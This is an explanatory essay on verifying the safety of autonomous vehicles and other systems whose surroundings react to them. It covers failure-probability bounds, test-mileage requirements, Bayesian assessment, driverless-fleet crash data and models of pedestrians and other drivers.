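# Verifying the safety of autonomous systems that interact with adaptive agents

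## What does it mean to verify a system when the agents around it react to it?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, with little human intervention, in surroundings its designers cannot fully predict. Examples include self-driving cars, drones and aircraft collision-avoidance systems. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) informally defines verification as determining whether a system meets a set of requirements. One of its sample requirements is an accident rate below one per million hours of daylight driving on major highways.

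Industry routinely verifies hardware and software. An engineer can test a brake pad on a rig that presses the same way however the pad performs. But the people around a car in traffic watch what it does, guess what it will do next and move accordingly, so the conditions in which the car must be safe depend partly on how the car behaves.

### A car approaches a pedestrian

Suppose a car approaches a crossing at 30 km/h and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. If the car slows early, the pedestrian may step out. If it keeps its speed, the pedestrian may wait, or may start to cross and then step back. The car may brake or carry on in response, which changes what the pedestrian sees. Engineers call this a closed loop, meaning that each side's actions affect what the other does next. The car is the system under test, which many papers call the "ego agent", and the pedestrian is one of the other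 agents.

Human drivers and pedestrians influence each other in this way. *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration* (Markkula, Lin and colleagues, 2023) lists several well-documented habits. Drivers who intend to give way often brake harder than they need to, which encourages the pedestrian to cross, and drivers who intend to go first may speed up. Pedestrians hesitate even when a car is yielding, though some start crossing before it has stopped.

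The usual mathematical description of such a situation is the Markov decision process. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, and a transition function that assigns to each state and action a probability distribution over the next state. At the crossing, the state holds the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian, and the car's actions are to brake, coast or accelerate. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. One run of the encounter, from first sight until the two have parted, produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions.

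In a Markov model, the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that affects what happens next. Pedestrians who have waited a long time accept smaller gaps in traffic, for example, so the state must include waiting time. Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, also had to add the delay between deciding and moving. Their simulated pedestrian chooses every 0.3 seconds whether to stop, walk, run or step back, based on a noisy view of the nearest vehicles, and begins to change its movement about a third of a second later.

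An agent model is a rule that stands in for the other agents during verification. Some agent models don't react to the system being verified. In *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), for example, the pedestrian takes random steps, equally likely in every direction. These steps can affect the car, but they don't depend on what it does. The choice between a model that reacts and one that doesn't can determine the result of verification.

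### From a specification to a failure probability

A safety specification is a precise condition that a whole trajectory either satisfies or violates. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from aviation in which two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Aircraft that are far enough apart at one moment may still violate this condition at another point in the flight. For the crossing, an engineer might require a post-encroachment time of at least 1.5 seconds. This is the time between one party passing the point where their paths cross and the other party passing it, so it can't be measured from a single state.

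Corso and colleagues then define the failure probability as an average. Score each trajectory 1 if it violates the specification and 0 if it does not, and take the expected score over everything that can vary around the system. They hold the system and its environment fixed, so neither needs to appear in the formula. Where other agents react, it is safer to write the conditions out:

failure probability = P(violation | policy, agent model, horizon)

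An accident probability has no meaning without a horizon, the period of operation it covers. In one case simulated in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), the probability of an accident exceeds 3% after 9,100 hours, a little more than a year of nonstop driving. The same probability for a single crossing would be disastrous. If accidents arrive at a constant rate, 3% over 9,100 hours means at least 3.3 accidents per million hours, over three times the limit in the highway requirement of Leahy and colleagues.

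The policy belongs in the condition for a less obvious reason. The probability of a trajectory is a product over its time steps, and each step contributes three factors:

P(car's action | state) × P(pedestrian's action | state) × P(next state | state, both actions)

The first factor is the car's policy and the second is the agent model. If we replace the policy but keep the pedestrian's rule the same, the new car brings about different states. The pedestrian applies the same rule to those states, and so steps out, waits and retreats in different proportions.

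Verification can underestimate a car's failure probability if it ignores how pedestrians react to that car. In an invented example, car A holds its speed, and pedestrians step out in front of it in 10% of encounters. It fails to stop in time in 1 in 50 of those cases. Car B slows early, so pedestrians step out in 90% of encounters, and it fails to stop in 1 in 1,000 of those cases. The failure probability per encounter is 0.1 × 0.02, or 20 in 10,000, for car A and 0.9 × 0.001, or 9 in 10,000, for car B. An engineer who evaluates car B with pedestrian behaviour recorded around car A will compute 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. Car B is safer than car A, but its true failure probability is nine times the engineer's figure.

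Experiments with people confirm the effect. In *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, 29 participants crossed in every trial in which an automated car yielded to them, but in only 54% to 57% of trials in which it was slowing for traffic lights. The 100% rate is to be expected, because the yielding car always stopped 3 metres short. In an experiment whose data Wang, Ebel and colleagues later used, people also started to cross sooner when a fast car braked earlier and stopped 8 metres away instead of 4.

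In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) tested two car controllers against two pedestrian models in simulation. The standard pedestrian in the driving simulator CARLA, which does not predict the car's motion, had several collisions. A pedestrian based on theories of human perception and decision-making had none with either controller. They then kept the human-like pedestrian and changed the distance at which one controller begins an emergency stop. Over 100 encounters, the shortest post-encroachment time rose from 1.05 to 1.80 seconds, and the share of encounters with abrupt braking fell from 83% to 17%. They had tuned the distance on the most dangerous of those same encounters, so the size of the gain is not an independent result. The experiments do show how much the probability of failure depends on the combination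 of car and pedestrian.

So far, the pedestrian's rule has stayed the same and only its inputs have changed. But people may also revise the rule itself as they learn how a new kind of car drives, which adds to what researchers call interaction-driven distribution shift.

### Chance and ignorance

Badings and colleagues separate aleatoric uncertainty, the natural variability of a process, from epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. A car will not reach exactly the same speed each time the driver presses the accelerator in the same way, and this variation is aleatoric. If the engineer knows only that the car weighs between 950 and 1,050 kg, the uncertainty about its weight is epistemic, and weighing the car would resolve it. The two kinds often occur together. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) mentions a coin of unknown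 bias, which involves aleatoric uncertainty about the outcome of a flip and epistemic uncertainty about the bias.

Pedestrians resemble that coin. Wang, Dogar and colleagues drew 100 simulated individuals and searched for the arrival time at which each came closest to the car. Only eight fell below the 1.5-second threshold, and only on some runs. The variation between runs is chance, but an engineer needs data to know what share of real pedestrians resembles those eight.

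Chance alone is fairly easy to handle in verification. If exactly half of all pedestrians stepped out at random, a computer could calculate the failure probability to any desired precision. "High uncertainty" in this subject therefore mostly means not knowing the true model. Leahy and colleagues call it a major challenge, and they list systems that change their own environment among the situations where it is worst. The University of Glasgow's *Self-driving cars may need to adapt to share roads safely with runners* (2026) reports that researchers at Glasgow and KAIST found runners much more likely than walkers to take risks around automated vehicles. A model based only on walkers would miss this difference, however many walkers an engineer simulated.

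One remedy is to replace the single model with a set of models. An interval Markov decision process gives each transition probability a range, and the verifier reports the highest failure probability that any model in the set allows. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that such ranges arise naturally when an engineer learns the model from finite data. If the data for car B show only that 80% to 95% of pedestrians step out, and that the car then fails between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 100 times, the overall failure probability lies anywhere from 4 to 95 in 10,000. Nearly all of that spread comes from uncertainty about how often the car fails when a pedestrian steps out. This approach is still new for systems in which several agents each choose their own actions. According to *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026), the standard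 models of such systems assume exactly known transition probabilities, which limits how far anyone can rely on the guarantees.

### Four kinds of result

Researchers who report that they have tested or verified a system may mean any of four things. For the car at the crossing they come to this:

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for all allowed behaviours | No pedestrian who keeps within fixed limits, such as a top speed of 3 m/s, can bring about a violation | Pedestrians who exceed the limits, and errors in the model of the car |
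| Upper bound with stated confidence | The failure probability is at most ε, by a procedure that is seldom wrong | Conditions other than those that produced the data |
| Point estimate | The best single figure for the failure probability | How far above it the truth may lie |
| Discovered failure | At least one trajectory violates the specification | How often such trajectories occur |

A proof is especially appealing when other agents react, because it uses no probabilities for the pedestrian's behaviour and so still holds if the pedestrian's habits change within the assumed limits. But it requires a mathematical model of the system, and Corso and colleagues point out that formal verification has difficulty with large problems because it considers every possible execution. They concentrate on methods that treat the system as a black box and learn about it only by running it.

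Falsification, the search for a trajectory that violates the specification, is the most common of these. A single confirmed violation disproves a claim that no failure is possible, but not a claim that failures occur at most once in a million crossings.

A search that finds no failures produces none of the four results. The Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how confident we can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found. An observed failure rate of zero also doesn't give an upper bound on the true rate. If a car completes 1,000 simulated crossings without a violation, its estimated failure probability is zero, but the true probability may well be 1 in 2,000.

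*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) examines whether sampling can replace proof in a related problem, certifying that a process reaches its target with probability one. In general, sampling alone cannot verify such a certificate for an unknown finite Markov decision process with any probabilistic guarantee, because a transition too rare to have appeared in the sample may invalidate it. This obstacle disappears if the engineer knows a minimum probability for every possible transition. If the minimum is 1 in 1,000, for instance, the chance that 10,000 independent trials miss a given transition is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Such a minimum may be available for a machine with a documented design, but it seems hard to establish for pedestrians.

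### "With confidence 1−δ, failure probability is at most ε"

Bounds computed from data contain two probabilities, one inside the other. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, prove a theorem of this form for systems that steer by camera. They record trajectories, count how often the camera misjudges each state and by how much, and put a confidence interval round each frequency. The intervals define an interval Markov decision process. A model checker, a program that computes the probability of satisfying a specification, then finds the worst case within it. In the notation used for most such bounds (theirs has β for ε and α for δ) the result is:

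P over datasets [ P over trajectories (violation) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability concerns what happens on the road. With ε = 1/10,000 per crossing, no more than one crossing in 10,000 should end in a violation over the long run. The outer probability concerns the data the engineer happens to collect. If the recorded trajectories are unusually favorable by chance, the intervals miss the true values and the computed limit may be too low. With δ = 0.05, if many teams each collected fresh data and followed the same procedure, at most about one in twenty would compute a limit below the true failure probability.

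The 95% confidence level, 1−δ, describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound. It is not the probability that this particular car is safe, because the car's failure probability is either below ε or it isn't. When the bound is wrong, δ doesn't limit the size of the error, so the true failure probability may be slightly above ε or a hundred times ε. A very small ε is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks when δ is large.

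Both numbers are also valid only if the data come from the conditions in which the system will operate. For a new environment, Peper and colleagues switch to Bayesian reasoning, which does assign probabilities to hypotheses. They collect a second dataset there and compute, for each state, the probability that the new behaviour still falls within the old intervals. They recommend summarising the whole system by the median of these probabilities, because states with little data would lower the minimum. But the median can be high even when almost half of the states fit badly, and these may include the state in which a pedestrian steps out.

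Their environment is also a fixed distribution, sampled afresh at each step regardless of what the system has done. That is reasonable for glare on a lens, but not for a pedestrian who watches the car. With such a pedestrian, a software update to the car is enough to change the distribution of trajectories. A bound from data gathered before the update then applies only to the old policy, even if the street and the people in it are the same.

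## How much failure-free operation does it take to bound a small failure probability?

The simplest data that can support a bound are the numbers of trials and failures. A trial might be one crossing, one flight or one mile of driving. Suppose each trial fails independently with the same unknown probability p. The chance that n trials all succeed is then (1−p)^n.

Take the car that completed 1,000 simulated crossings without a violation. If its failure probability were 1 in 100, it would have had about 1 chance in 23,000 of such a record, so the engineer can rule that value out. If it were 1 in 2,000, the chance would be 61%, and the record gives no reason to doubt it. The bound lies where a clean record becomes just unlikely enough. With confidence 1−δ, the engineer rules out every p for which

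(1−p)^n ≤ δ

and the largest p that survives is 1 − δ^(1/n). For large n this is very nearly ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence δ is 0.05 and ln 20 is almost exactly 3, so the bound is about 3/n. A thousand clean crossings therefore support a failure probability of at most 3 in 1,000. Turned round, showing that p is at most ε takes about 3/ε trials without a failure.

If k of the trials fail, the engineer adds up the chances of seeing k failures or fewer and finds the p that makes the total equal δ:

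Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n,i) p^i (1−p)^(n−i) = δ

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials fail. At 95% confidence the bound is about 4.7/n after one failure and 17/n after ten. The number of trials needed comes to:

| Bound on the failure probability | No failures | 1 failure | 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,700 | 17,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.7 million | 17 million |
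| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 17 billion |

The engineer has to choose the column before the test starts. Planning 3,000 trials but extending the test to 4,700 if one failure occurs gives the car two chances to pass. Under this rule, a car whose true failure probability is exactly 10⁻³ passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The highway requirement of less than one accident per million hours falls in the middle row. A hundred cars would have to drive day and night for almost three and a half years without an accident to show that they meet it.

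### Two calculations that shaped the field

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test aircraft against a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this requirement fails once in 10¹⁰ hours on average, so the first failure in a test of a single copy would take more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years, and bounding the failure rate at the required level with 95% confidence would take three times as long.

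They also examined two ways to avoid such a long test. The first is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In a program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version errs on one input in a million, and the errors are independent, two versions err together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But separate teams can make the same mistake. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, far more errors coincided than would be expected if they were independent. Confirming independence at the level an aircraft needs would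 take as long as the test that voting was meant to replace.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock did the equivalent calculation for cars, working out how far self-driving cars must drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving round the clock at 25 miles per hour. Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles. More common events need much less driving: 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

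The requirement runs to billions of miles largely because the margin is only 20%. The calculation also uses a normal approximation to the number of deaths, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises as inaccurate when crashes are few. With the exact bound, five deaths in a billion miles are few enough to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles. Cars half as deadly as human drivers would have a slightly better than even chance of five or fewer deaths over that distance.

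### What driverless fleets have accumulated

One fleet has now driven almost the distance that looked out of reach in 2016. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crash category | Waymo, per million miles | 95% interval | Human benchmark | Reduction |
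|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.03 | 0.21 | 95% |

The published figures imply about 183, 80 and 3 crashes. The intervals here are calculated from those counts with the exact Poisson method, a close relative of the binomial bound that Waymo also uses. They don't account for any error in the benchmark. The interval for serious crashes is wide relative to the rate because there were only about three, but its upper end is still less than a sixth of the human figure.

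Setting the benchmark takes more judgement than counting the crashes. Waymo builds it from police records, leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because people fail to report about a third of injury crashes. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied the method to 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, and divided the crashes into eleven types. In the newest data, the results vary widely by type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against the 404 the benchmark predicts, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, against a predicted 169. The gain may be smaller for front-to-rear crashes partly because they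 depend heavily on how a following driver reacts to the car ahead.

An independent comparison found a smaller effect in the same direction. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. It found 64 over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

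Nobody can yet compare driverless taxis with human drivers on fatal crashes. At the 2013 national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. With one death, it would take 435 million miles to bring the bound down to the human rate. The national rate also includes freeways and motorcycles, so it is a poor match for taxis on city streets. Waymo says it has too few miles to detect a difference, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

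### What prior knowledge adds

These bounds use no knowledge of the car from before the trials, but engineers usually have some from analysing the design, testing parts of it or watching similar systems. Bayesian inference expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and updates it with the record of trials. This gives the probability that this car's p is below the limit, which a confidence level does not.

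A failure-free record provides little information about very small values of p, so the answer depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which few engineers could defend in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify much less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply to cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states a confidence θ that p is no greater than some engineering goal g, and a tiny lower bound on p. The method then searches all the priors that fit those statements for the one that gives the least support to the claim.

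When no failures have occurred, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at the goal g, and the rest just above the limit ε that the assessor wants to claim. A car at that point is unsafe, but only just, so it is the hardest to distinguish from a safe one. The odds that the claim is true after n clean miles are then

odds after = odds before × [(1−g)/(1−ε)]^n

Let ε be the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and let the goal g be a hundredth of ε. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal has odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the failure-free record has to multiply the odds by only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts out 10% confident has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles lies between the two.

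The method can cut the failure-free driving required by three quarters, but only if the assessor has good grounds to be 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a safety subsystem could provide these grounds if it can stop the car and is simple enough to verify by conventional means. This is a demanding requirement when the danger comes from other people, because they also react when the car stops in traffic. The method cannot support a claim stronger than the goal itself, however much failure-free driving the car completes.

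After one death, an assessor with the 90% prior needs 3.88 billion miles to claim a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for someone whose prior treats all values of p as equally likely.

The detail in which the log records a failure can matter just as much. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records one failure without its type, the assessor's confidence drops, but further failure-free operation restores it. If the log records the failure as a needless intervention, and the assessor's prior knowledge limits only the total failure probability, the worst-case confidence falls to zero and no later record can raise it. This happens because that knowledge is consistent with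 a prior under which a good monitor never intervenes needlessly, so one needless intervention proves that the monitor is not good. An assessor who uses the less detailed log and believes the result is conservative may therefore be too optimistic. To avoid this problem, the assessor needs separate evidence that neither kind of failure can be arbitrarily rare.

What counts as a failure can be unclear in a closed loop. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have been needless or it may have prevented a collision. Salako and Muhammad note that deciding which requires reconstructing what would have happened without the braking, including how other road users would have responded. The failure count therefore depends on a model of those road users as well as on observation.

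Prior knowledge can also guide a system while it works. In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) simulate an underwater robot that inspects the six chains holding a floating wind farm and cleans them where necessary. They model this as a continuous-time Markov chain, in which each transition, such as from cleaning to a failed attempt, has a rate per unit of time. They replace the uncertain rates with intervals and handle common and rare events differently.

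Failed cleaning attempts are common enough to count. The updated rate is a weighted average of the prior rate λ₀ and the observed one:

new rate = (t₀λ₀ + failures) / (t₀ + observed time)

where t₀ says how many minutes of observation the prior is worth. If the prior rate is 1 failure in 50 minutes, t₀ is 50, and the robot then fails twice in 50 minutes, the new rate is 3 in 100 minutes. Using a range for t₀ and λ₀ gives an interval. Catastrophic damage should never occur during the mission, so there is nothing to count. For that rate the framework uses a few partial statements, much as conservative Bayesian inference does, and computes the lowest and highest average rate that any matching prior would yield after the time survived so far.

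Before each cleaning attempt, a model checker uses the intervals to compute a range for the probability of mission failure, which must not exceed 5%, and a range for the energy the mission will use. In the simulated run, the robot failed twice at the third chain. All eight of its plans for the remaining chains were acceptable before the first attempt, but only five were acceptable before the third attempt, which succeeded. This is a useful way to decide whether to try again, though 5% is far higher than the failure probabilities in aviation or road traffic. The intervals also cover the averages that different priors produce, so they aren't confidence bounds on the true rates. Finally, the chains don't respond to the robot's habits, as an adaptive agent might.

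### When the trials are not alike

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and that neither the system nor its surroundings change. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list reasons why failures cluster. A run of similar inputs can keep the software in conditions it handles badly, one error can corrupt its internal state, and conditions can grow steadily harsher, as when an aircraft flies into a storm.

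Clustering reduces the number of independent trials. If an engineer recorded the 1,000 clean crossings on 20 days, and each day's weather and crowd determined whether the car could cope, there were only 20 independent trials, and the bound is 14%, not 0.3%. Trials across a large fleet can also be clustered, because all the cars run the same software and a power cut that darkens a city's traffic lights tests them all at once. Encounters with regular commuters are not independent either, because the commuters meet the same taxis every morning and remember what happened the day before.

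Salako and Zhao extend conservative Bayesian inference to allow for clustered failures and find that testing can become futile. If the assessor starts with too little confidence, more failure-free operation eventually lowers that confidence, because a long run without failures is also consistent with a system that fails often but in long, widely separated bursts.

A software update breaks the second assumption. Waymo pools its miles over all software releases, which is reasonable for measuring how the service as a whole has affected crash rates. But no single policy, including the current one, drove all 271.3 million miles. Waymo relies on a separate approval process for each new release.

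Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of an old record survives a change. They suppose that the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show at 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. The assessor is then confident to degree φ that the new version is no worse:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
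| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With 80% confidence that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. This is partly because the calculation assumes nothing else about the new version, while the calculation for the old one included the 90% prior. Beyond a certain point, extending the old version's record further increases the miles the new version needs. Near-certainty that the old version was extremely safe does not remove the 20% doubt about the new one. At an assumed five million miles a week, 170 million miles would take about eight months, and a company that changed its software more often than that would never finish the test.

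The same table applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city, but the confidence φ then has to come from comparing the two cities. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) work through a milder case in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, where a car stays in one city and winter gives way to summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which they take as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no worse. They also assume 80% prior confidence, in each season, that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 about as much as 120 summer ones would. The gain levels off, so further winter driving adds little.

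The frequency of rain or darkness is easy to compare between cities, but people in a new city may also behave differently. Two cities with the same weather and traffic density may differ in how closely drivers follow other cars or how readily pedestrians step into the road. A list of difficult scenarios will miss these differences unless it describes behaviour as well as conditions.

A growing fleet can change how other drivers behave even if the city and the software stay the same. Suppose drivers cut in front of a driverless taxi on 2% of trips while such taxis are rare, but on 6% once they have learned that the taxis always brake. If each cut-in is as dangerous as before, the failure probability per trip triples. If n early trips without a failure gave a bound of 3/n, they now support a bound of only 9/n. Pooled statistics would be slow to reveal the change, because years of earlier miles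 would dilute the recent ones.

An engineer can protect the bound against part of this by counting cut-ins instead of trips. The early record then bounds the probability of failure per cut-in, and the engineer can multiply that bound by the cut-in frequency in the newest data. This works only while drivers cut in the same way as before. If they also learn to leave a smaller gap, the early record, however long, will contain few examples of what the taxi now faces.

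## How are the other agents modelled, and what do errors in the model do to the result?

Simulation makes up for the shortage of road data because engineers can run millions of encounters and choose who takes part in them. But every simulation needs an agent model that predicts what the other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians will do next. The resulting failure probability is correct for the simulated people, but its accuracy for real people depends on how closely the model matches their behaviour, especially in the few seconds before a crash.

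### Replaying recorded motion

The simplest agent model replays a recording of real traffic. At each step, every other car moves to its recorded position for that moment. The motion is entirely human, but these cars can't respond when the tested car does something different from the recording.

Suppose a log begins with two cars travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the second 20 metres behind the first. After two seconds the first car brakes at 3 m/s². The driver behind takes one second to react, brakes equally hard and stops 5 metres behind it. An engineer now puts new software in the first car and replays the second car's motion from the log.

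If the new software brakes two seconds earlier, at the same gentle rate, the replayed car behind continues at full speed until three seconds into the log and hits it. A real driver would have reacted after one second and stopped 5 metres short, as before, so the collision is an artefact of the simulation.

If the new software instead brakes two seconds later than the original, at 8 m/s², the replayed car starts to slow one second before the car in front does and stops more than 11 metres short of it. A real driver would still be at full speed when the brake lights came on. With a one-second reaction time and braking of 5 m/s², that driver would hit the stopped car at about 6 m/s, a collision that the replay does not show.

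*TreeIRL* (2025) warns of the first error, noting that a tested car slightly slower than the logged one can suffer improbable collisions from behind. It therefore limits runs to 20 seconds and counts only collisions that the tested car could have avoided by slowing down. This removes most of the false collisions, but also any real ones that needless braking would cause.

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,636 scenarios in which the tested car plausibly departs from the log, for instance by changing lane or taking a different turn. When the other cars replayed their logged movements, at least one collided with the tested car in 83% of the scenarios. The team chose departures that would put pressure on the surrounding traffic, so ordinary tests would produce fewer such collisions.

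Replay can also make software look safer than it is. *REINS* (2026) tested two planners, the programs that choose a car's path, on recorded highway traffic. When the recorded vehicles within 50 metres switched to a reactive rule once an interaction began, the collision rate rose from 6.1% to 6.9% for one planner and from 12.8% to 15.4% for the other. The comparison doesn't establish which figures are nearer the truth, because the reactive rule is also a model.

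### Hand-written rules

The most common reactive rule is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, which computes a car's acceleration from its speed v and the gap s to the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v₀ the desired speed and s* the desired gap, which grows with speed and with how fast the car is closing on the one in front. The exponent δ, usually 4, sets how sharply acceleration falls near v₀. On an open road the last term is close to zero and the car settles at v₀. When the gap falls below s*, the last term exceeds 1 and the car brakes.

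In the example with late, hard braking, an IDM driver would not have hit the first car. The basic IDM rule has no reaction time and no limit on how hard a car can brake, so it leaves out collisions that depend on slow or weak human braking. An IDM driver also responds only to the vehicle ahead in its lane and can't wave someone through, edge forward at a junction or swerve.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes nuPlan, a widely used benchmark that offers both replayed and IDM traffic. In the reactive version, only vehicles react. The developers did not make pedestrians and cyclists reactive because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. A good result with "reactive agents" in nuPlan therefore provides no evidence about interaction with pedestrians, who step out or wait exactly as they did in the log.

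*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the IDM drivers with learned ones. One "planner" it tests repeats what the human driver did in the log, and this scores 76 out of 100 among IDM traffic and 94 among learned agents. The planner's driving is the same in both tests, so the difference presumably comes from how the other cars behave. In one of the junctions shown, the IDM car forces its way through, while the learned agent yields to the tested car. A planner that itself follows IDM lost about two points from the change, and a learned planner gained five.

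Other comparisons point the opposite way. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) reports that Hagedorn and colleagues made a similar replacement and found that IDM traffic overestimates planners' performance, by different amounts that change their ranking. It attributes part of this to the scoring, which penalises planners for departing from the human log even when they drive well. Engineers can't correct an IDM result by adding a fixed safety margin, because the size and direction of the error vary between planners.

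The parameters of a rule also matter more than its formula suggests. *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (2026) tested ways of fitting a traffic simulator to measured speeds. A 10% change to parameters that engineers usually leave alone could more than double the error in the simulated speeds. One of these parameters was the length of the simulation's time step, which has no counterpart on a real road.

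### Models fitted to traffic and radar data

A statistical model draws the next action at random, with probabilities estimated from observed traffic. Aviation has relied on such models for decades, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory's encounter models, which start from radar tracks of aircraft over the United States. The simulation first draws an altitude, airspeed, turn rate and climb rate for each aircraft, in the combinations that occur in the data. At every later step it draws a new turn rate, climb rate and acceleration, given the current ones. Engineers then add a collision-avoidance system to one of the aircraft and count the remaining near misses.

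One version of the encounter model treats the two aircraft as independent. Another links their motions, for encounters in which air traffic control has probably stepped in. Both describe flight without avoidance manoeuvres, so to simulate the other aircraft dodging as well, the engineer has to add a separate model of how its pilot or equipment responds.

Road researchers build similar models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and estimated how often each combination of distance and relative speed occurs. In their cut-in test, the other car changes lane at constant speed along a fixed curve. The model therefore covers the distances and relative speeds at which drivers cut in, but not how they react if the tested car does not make room.

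One study simulates whole trips in a small town where every vehicle follows a behaviour model fitted to data. The simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash records, and the mix of crash types resembles Ann Arbor's. Few agent models have passed a check on events this rare, but the check covers only human drivers interacting with each other. Autoware, the open-source driving software tested later in the study, crashed about a thousand times as often. It must therefore have created many situations that rarely occur between human drivers, and the crash records can't be used to confirm that the simulated drivers behave realistically in them.

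### Learned simulators

Since about 2023, the leading agent models have been neural networks trained on large sets of recorded drives. Many work like language models. SMART, one of the best known, has a fixed vocabulary of short movements, each lasting half a second. For each road user, the network uses the map and everyone's recent positions to assign a probability to every movement, and the simulator samples one of them. All the road users then move for half a second, and the network predicts again. Diffusion models, another common type, start from random noise and refine it step by step into paths for the whole scene.

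Because the tested car's position is among the inputs, such agents can in principle show any reaction found in the data, including yielding and hesitation. But they can't react between draws, and a car at 15 m/s covers 7.5 metres in the half second from one draw to the next. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) note in *RLFTSim* that this may make agents less responsive when events move quickly.

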